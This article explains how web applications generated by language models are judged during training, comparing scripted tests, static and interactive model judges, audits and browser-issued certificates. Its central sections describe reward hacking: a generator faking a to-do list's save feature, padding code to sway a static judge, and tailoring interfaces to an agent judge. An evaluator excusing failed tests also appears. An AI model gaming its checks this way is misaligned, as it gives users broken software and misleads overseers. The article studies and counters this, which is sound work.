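In a training run by Xiao and colleagues, GPT-5.6 Luna judged the generated pages by testing them. It took 214 seconds per page on average and accounted for 39.9 percent of training time. It completed only 65.8 percent of its tasks, though defects in the pages may have caused some of the failures.

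Their alternative is a prewritten script that clicks through each page and checks the results. Computing a reward took 2 seconds with the script, compared with 130 seconds with WebGen-Agent's method. Total time per sample fell much less, from 392 to 281 seconds, because writing the pages and updating the model took most of the remaining time.

The scripted reward combines the share of passed checks with visual similarity to the original page. After fine-tuning and GRPO, Qwen3.5-9B's scores rose from 24.7 to 48.5 on the first of the two benchmarks above and from 35.6 to 48.4 on the second. Both benchmarks use models to judge the pages, so the improvement isn't limited to passing scripts. *WebVibe*, which replays a fixed list of actions, also reported clear gains on an outside benchmark.

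Scripts can train the feedback as well as the generator. Meng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Loop, Not Just the Page*, trained one model to write a page, criticise it and repair it. The critic reads only the requirements and the source code. During training, browser tests reveal whether it identified the broken requirements correctly, and its reward also depends on how useful its advice was:

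helpfulness = average score of the repaired pages − score of the original page

For the first 15 updates, the critic's reward depends only on correct diagnosis, because the value of its advice also depends on how well the model can carry out repairs. After training, the critic needs no browser. With this method, Qwen3.5-9B reached 38.9 percent on WebGen-Bench, 15.4 points more than before. Lu and colleagues' older, smaller model scored 45.4 percent, but that model had a judge testing its websites while it worked.

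Scripts are faster than interactive judges but less flexible. An interactive judge can look for a button that says "Follow", as a user would, whereas Xiao and colleagues' scripts find each button by a hidden label in the code, such as "follow-button-salesforce". A page that works perfectly can therefore fail because it lacks the expected labels. In one test, the untrained model supplied only 6.9 percent of these labels and passed 0.75 percent of the checks. GRPO alone raised the model's score on the first benchmark from 24.7 to 34.9 points, but fine-tuning the model first on pages that contained the labels raised the score to 48.5.

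## How training can exploit the judge, and the countermeasures

A judge that scores nearly every application correctly at the start of training can score most applications incorrectly by the end, even though the judge hasn't changed. This happens because training makes the generator produce more and more of whatever the judge scores too highly.

Suppose a judge tests the to-do list by adding an item, clicking Save and looking for the green success message, but never reloads the page. The generator can write the application in two ways. The proper way saves items in the browser's storage and reads them back when the page loads. This works in 60 percent of attempts, and in the rest, Save visibly fails. The shortcut only adds the item to the page and shows the message, so it always looks right until someone reloads. The table is calculated from these invented figures.

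| Attempts that use the shortcut | Average reward | Applications that keep their items | Judge's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.61 | 59% | 98% |
| 50% | 0.80 | 30% | 50% |
| 100% | 1.00 | 0% | 0% |

A researcher who tested the judge before training would find it 98 percent accurate. But the shortcut always earns 1, while the proper method earns 0.6 on average, so GRPO favours the shortcut. With eight rollouts per prompt, about 15 percent of groups contain at least one shortcut at the start of training, so GRPO can reinforce it from then on. The average reward rises steadily, so a developer who watches only the reward would see what looks like progress.

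Training could also remove the difference in reward between the two methods. If the generator learns to write the storage code reliably, both earn 1.

*The Verification Horizon* treats such reward hacking as inevitable because every reward is imperfect. People often can't state an expectation until something violates it. A user who asks for a to-do list may not think to specify that items should survive a reload until they reload the page and find the list empty, so the rubric may omit that requirement too.

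### Longer code for a static judge

The Qwen Team saw a simple exploit when it trained models to build web pages. Its static judge receives the source code, any browser errors and several screenshots, including one with hidden sections opened. It scores each rubric item from 0 to 10. The largest share of items covers function, followed by content (19.0 percent), visual quality (13.3), layout (12.9), user experience (9.3) and technical quality (7.2).

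To validate this judge, the Qwen Team compared its scores with human evaluations of eight models on 671 tasks. The judge ranked the models much as people did. Kendall's τ, which ranges from −1 for reversed rankings to 1 for identical ones, was 0.714 with one judge model and 0.786 with another. If there were no ties, the two judge models ordered 24 and 25 of the 28 pairs of models as people did.

However, the judges agreed with people on only 34 to 41 percent of individual comparisons between two applications. The paper doesn't explain how it counts ties, which may account for some of the disagreement. These lower figures are still more relevant to GRPO, which compares individual applications instead of averages over hundreds of tasks. The two judge models' rankings also agreed more closely with each other (τ of at least 0.93) than with the human ranking, so the judges probably share some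 mistakes.

When the Qwen Team used static judges as rewards, the generators learned to raise their scores by writing increasingly long CSS, which controls a page's appearance, and JavaScript, which controls its behaviour. The judge's instructions may explain why. They direct it to look for evidence of each feature in the code and state that dynamic behaviours "can only be verified via code". A function called "restoreItems" can look like evidence that a to-do list survives a reload, even if the program never calls it.

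A stricter version of the instructions, which includes a warning that the presence of code doesn't prove that a feature works, raised agreement on individual comparisons by only 1 to 2 percentage points.

### Training with Qwen's interactive judge

The Qwen Team's interactive judge uses one-shot planning. A preparation step collects the page's accessibility tree, the browser's state and the keys the page responds to. It also produces two checklists, one for critical requirements and one for details. The planner then writes a list of actions from a fixed set that includes clicking, scrolling, hovering, filling in forms, pressing keys and navigating.

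Playwright carries out the actions and records screenshots, changes to the DOM and console output. A judge model then scores frames sampled from the recording, together with the source code, against the checklists.

The team compared training curves for this judge and two static ones, which it calls "visual" and "hybrid". The generator trained with the interactive judge reached higher test scores, and its output length stayed stable. The team attributes this to the reward coming from run-time behaviour instead of source code, but that can't be the whole explanation, because the interactive judge also reads the code. Still, a recording of a button that does nothing is evidence the judge can weigh against an impressive-looking function. The result also fits Chi and colleagues' experiment, in which a trace-only reward led to 35.7 percent less code than a code-only reward.

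The curves are weaker evidence about other kinds of exploitation. The to-do shortcut takes less code than a working application, so a chart of output length wouldn't reveal it. The description of the experiment also doesn't specify which judge produced the test scores. If the interactive judge produced them, the generator trained with that judge had an advantage.

In a second experiment, an intermediate version of Qwen3.7-Plus produced four attempts per request, and the team fine-tuned that version on attempts that the interactive judge selected. Its score on an internal human evaluation rose from 78 to 84, and its rating on the automated QwenWebBench from 1509 to 1545.

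The human evaluation is the best evidence that this judge's choices help, because people assessed the result. However, the team doesn't report the same experiment with a static judge or random selection, so some of the gain may come from the extra fine-tuning. Selection also optimizes less strongly against the judge than reinforcement learning does. If 2 percent of attempts use the to-do shortcut, the judge can select one in at most 8 percent of groups of four. Reinforcement learning can increase the share of attempts that use the shortcut with every update.

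The team later used the judge to train Qwen3.7-Max, which ranked fourth on Code Arena at its release, behind only Claude models. The ranking reflects the full training process, so it doesn't show how much the judge contributed.

The Qwen Team also repeated the browser sessions and scoring five times on the same generated applications for 300 tasks. The ratings had a standard deviation of 5.0 points for Claude Opus 4.7 and 10.4 for an intermediate version of Qwen3.7-Max. The two models were roughly 40 points apart, so the judge is consistent enough to distinguish them. However, GRPO uses individual scores, and an average over 300 tasks doesn't show how much those change between runs.

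### Scalability, faithfulness and robustness

*The Verification Horizon* sets out three criteria for a reward. Scalability means that the reward is practical to calculate for every attempt in training. Faithfulness is how well the reward reflects what the user wants. Robustness means that the reward stays reliable on unusual or adversarial inputs and as the generator learns to score well.

| Verifier | Scalability | Faithfulness | Robustness |
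|---|---|---|---|
| Unit tests | Good | Poor, because they cover little of the user's intent | Fairly good |
| Language-model judges | Good | Good | Poor |
| Expert review | Poor | Good | Good |

Interactive judges are hard to place in the table. They can observe behaviour that a static judge has to infer, which should improve faithfulness and robustness, but each session takes more time and computation. One-shot planning recovers some of the lost scalability. The evidence for greater robustness is mainly the training curves above.

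How much each kind of mistake matters also depends on how developers use the verdicts. When they select examples from a large pool, as MiniMax does, the judge mainly has to let few bad applications pass. In reinforcement learning, it has to rank the attempts correctly and give them sufficiently different scores, so a judge that gives every application the same low score is useless, even if its criticism is justified.

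### Applications designed for the judge

Training can also make applications easier for the judge to use without making them better for people. If the judge is a computer-use agent that often can't move sliders, it will wrongly fail applications with sliders more often, and training will push the generator towards using buttons instead.

*Computer-Use Agents as Judges for Generative User Interface* (Lin, Hu and colleagues, 2025) studies the deliberate redesign of interfaces for such agents. Its benchmark, AUI-Gym, has 1,560 tasks, 30 for each of 52 applications. GPT-5 proposed the tasks, and people filtered out poor ones. For each generated website, GPT-5 also decides whether a task is possible and, if so, writes a program to check whether the agent has completed it. For example, if the task is to add five meals to a meal tracker, the program checks whether the day's meal count is at least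 5.

A coding model builds each website, and a computer-use agent tries the tasks. The coding model then revises the website using a list of impossible tasks and a summary of the agent's difficulties. The table shows the results before and after revision with both kinds of feedback.

| Coding model | Tasks possible | Tasks the agent completed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 67.9% → 81.5% | 24.5% → 26.0% |
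| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 42.1% → 60.1% | 7.3% → 19.0% |
| GPT-4o | 36.3% → 43.1% | 8.8% → 16.1% |

Many of the revised websites had plainer styling, higher contrast and simpler layouts. Some put more controls on the first screen to reduce scrolling. A light-show application gained "increase" and "reduce" buttons beside its sliders.

Revision had a mixed effect on ease of use. For the two weaker coding models, the agent completed a larger share of the possible tasks afterward. For GPT-5, that share fell from 36 to 32 percent, so the small overall gain came from making more tasks possible. The coding models revised their websites from written feedback, with no change to their weights. If developers used the agent's success as a training reward, a generator could learn these design preferences and apply them to every request.

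Some of the changes probably help people too, because they add ways to use the application or remove obstacles that people and agents share. Higher contrast makes text easier to read in sunlight or with poor eyesight, buttons beside a slider help someone who has trouble dragging, and clear borders make it more obvious where to click.

Other changes could make an application worse. The requests in AUI-Gym include a website with a hand-drawn, watercolour look and a vibrant, dynamic light show, and plain styling would defeat the purpose of both. Putting every control on the first screen can also create clutter. A judge with a limited number of steps might score a to-do list higher if it deletes everything with one click than if it asks for confirmation, although the confirmation protects people from mistakes.

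Lin and colleagues measured task support and agent success, so their results can't distinguish the helpful changes from the harmful ones. A developer could distinguish them by having people use both versions and comparing their success, speed and preferences. If a change helps only the agent, the developer should improve the agent or the harness instead of rewarding the change.

Text inside an application also reaches the judge and may sway its verdict.

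### Hidden tests, audits and spot checks

Varying the judge's tests reduces the average reward for a shortcut, but occasional changes may not reduce it enough to favor the proper method. If the judge in the opening example reloads the page for a quarter of the prompts, the shortcut earns 0.75 on average, still more than the proper method's 0.6. The judge would have to reload for more than 40 percent of the prompts for the proper method to earn more. If the generator could write the storage code correctly 90 percent of the time, reloading for just over 10 percent would be enough.

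All rollouts for one prompt should get the same tests, so the tests have to vary between prompts. Each prompt then covers fewer possible faults unless the developer runs longer sessions. Hiding the tests from the generator doesn't keep them secret for long if they affect the reward, because training gradually reinforces whatever passes them. Developers also need some tests that they never use for training, even though the generator can't learn from the faults those tests find.

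A stronger judge can audit a sample of the applications. If the ordinary judge's scores rise while the auditor's stay flat or fall, the generator may be exploiting the ordinary judge. The auditor costs more per application and may miss the same faults as the ordinary judge, especially if the two use related models or the same checklist.

The Qwen Team's work on judging complete code repositories shows other problems with auditors. Its evaluator could run the software but often only read the code. It sometimes repaired bugs before scoring the repository, or excused a failed test by arguing that the software's behaviour was acceptable. The evaluator initially picked the best of up to four repositories in 57.9 percent of tasks. Better instructions raised this to 67.4 percent, but adding more rules lowered it to 59.6 percent. In a later comparison using the instructions that produced 67.4 percent,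 the strongest model, Claude Opus 4.7, reached 70.4 percent. These figures come from comparisons with the repositories' tests, so an auditor of web applications may do better or worse.

Human reviewers can notice problems that nobody put on a checklist, but they can inspect only a small sample. If a shortcut appears in 5 percent of applications, a random sample of 60 has a 95 percent chance of containing at least one. If it appears in 1 percent, the chance is 45 percent. At five minutes per application, 60 checks take five hours. Reviewers also have to try the right action, because someone who just adds an item and leaves will miss the same fault that the judge missed. Developers are more likely to find shortcuts if they choose applications with unusually large increases in reward or disagreements between judges, but such a sample no longer gives an unbiased estimate of how common the fault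 is.

### Renewing the judge

These checks help only if developers act on the results. The Qwen Team argues that no fixed reward stays effective as the generator improves, so developers must keep improving the verifier. An old judge can fail because the generator has learned to exploit it, or because the judge gives every good application the same score.

For programming tasks, the team regularly samples recent attempts, has a reviewing agent look for new shortcuts, and adds recurring ones to a monitor before training continues. Developers could do the same with an interactive judge. After finding the to-do shortcut, they could add a reload test, check it on applications with known faults, and resume training.

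Renewing the judge makes progress harder to measure. A generator's average reward may drop from 0.9 to 0.6 because the new judge finds more faults, even if the generator's applications haven't become worse. Developers therefore need to run both judges on the same saved applications and keep a separate test for comparing versions of the generator. Each update also needs new labels and can introduce new mistakes. The paper reports no experiment in which the team renewed its frontend judge during training, and supports renewal only with the general argument and the team's experience with programming tasks.

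### Database checks in cloned websites

Deterministic checks avoid some of these problems by using ordinary code to decide whether a condition is true. They suit tasks with a definite result, such as adding an order to a database.

*Safe and Scalable Web Agent Learning via Recreated Websites* (Chae, Park and Ritter, 2026) introduced VeriEnv to create such checks for training web agents. A coding agent receives screenshots of a real website and writes a working copy with its own code and database, along with Python functions for reading the copy's data. It tests the copy in a browser and repairs the faults it finds.

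A language model then writes tasks and a validation program for each one. In a copy of an apartment website, one task is to find the name and price of the cheapest listing in Columbus, Ohio. The program finds the answer by calling the Python functions, and the reward depends on whether the web agent's answer contains it. The web agent can use only the website, so it can't call those functions.

The researchers report 149 websites and 7,400 tasks, with each website costing $3.60 and taking 83.5 minutes on average. But in an analysis of 136 websites, 39 didn't become usable training environments.

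Deterministic checks can also be wrong. Four graduate students reviewed a small sample and found that 90 percent of the tasks were possible, but only 76 percent of the validators judged completion correctly. The errors most often occurred because resetting a database filled it with different random data, which can make a stored answer out of date. Running the validation program again can correct this, but until then the same check may give the same wrong verdict every time.

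Training on successful attempts in 97 of the copied websites raised Qwen3-4B's success rate on WebArena-Lite, a separate benchmark, from 7.9 to 13.9 percent, and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct's from 3.0 to 12.7 percent. Chae and colleagues used the validators to select fine-tuning examples and left reinforcement learning for future work, so they haven't tested how well the validators withstand it.

Checking newly generated software is harder because the software itself may be faulty. The original to-do application stores "buy milk" but shows an empty list after a reload, so a validator that searched the storage would find the item and pass the application. A deterministic check would have to reload the page and check the displayed list.

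### Browser-issued certificates

In *WebWorld* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a vision-language model examines a generated page and suggests a repair. The result can become training data only if it passes deterministic checks by a program that runs the page in a browser.

The program first turns the model's criticism into a contract that specifies a condition the repaired page must meet, the actions for checking it, and the earlier behaviour that must still work. In a finance application, for example, the condition might be that clicking "Today" activates that filter. A later contract can require the totals to match the filtered transactions while the filter still works.

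After the repair, the browser repeats the actions. The program issues an acceptance certificate only if

target(before) = 0, target(after) = 1, and p(after) = 1 for every p in P

where P is the set of conditions that the page met in earlier rounds. This prevents the system from accepting a repair that fixes the totals but breaks the filter. In one game, a repair added a prominent failure card without any action that could show it was genuine, and the program rejected it.

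The program certified 42,860 repairs and refused 24,350. Of the certificates, 42.3 percent came from repeating the exact actions in the contract, 22.5 percent from an interaction test that had previously failed, and 16.4 percent from reaching the target by an equivalent route. The other 18.8 percent relied on a local visual change or an addition to the page's static content, so not every certificate proves that a control works.

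The researchers fine-tuned models on 32,800 certified repairs and compared them with models fine-tuned on the same number of unfiltered examples. WebWorld-27B, trained on the certified repairs, scored 52.7 on HTMLBench-400 and 85.5 on MiniAppBench, while the unfiltered version scored 47.4 and 70.6. Part of the 14.9-point difference on MiniAppBench arose because training on unfiltered examples made the model worse. Qwen3.5-27B, from the family of models the researchers started with, scored 76.5 on that benchmark without this training, 9.0 points below WebWorld-27B.

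A comparison of 9-billion-parameter models gives better evidence about the certificates. Each model learned from the same number of examples, but the rule for accepting them differed:

| Acceptance rule | HTMLBench score | Browser tests passed |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered examples | 44.5 | 34.1% |
| Repairs without a certificate | 44.9 | 31.0% |
| No check of earlier behaviour | 46.0 | 31.9% |
| Vision-language model decides | 48.0 | 33.4% |
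| Full certificate | 49.3 | 40.6% |

Letting the vision-language model decide produced most of the gain in the total score but did not raise the share of browser tests passed. Only the full certificate raised that share. The researchers trained each model once, so the small differences may be noise, but the certificate's 7-point lead over the vision-language model's judgment is less likely to be noise.

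Wu and colleagues' claim that the model can't fool the browser holds only for the conditions the program checks. The vision-language model's criticism still determines what goes into the contract, and the faulty to-do list could pass a contract that requires only a success message after Save. The system's 14 standard interaction tests include clicks, key presses and form submissions, but no reload.

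The certificates also require up to ten rounds of criticism, repair and testing per page, which takes more work than simple filtering. So far, the method works only on applications contained in a single HTML file. As with VeriEnv, the checks select examples for fine-tuning, and the researchers haven't used them as a reward in reinforcement learning.

A browser check can measure the contrast between text and background, but not whether a design suits a brand or whether someone using a screen reader will find the page confusing. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that taste, brand identity and finer points of accessibility still depend on the vision-language model's judgment. The Qwen Team likewise regards the feel of an animation, the comfort of a layout and the polish of a page as unsolved problems for automated judges. If the reward includes these qualities, the generator can still learn to exploit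 the model that scores them, even when the functional checks are reliable.
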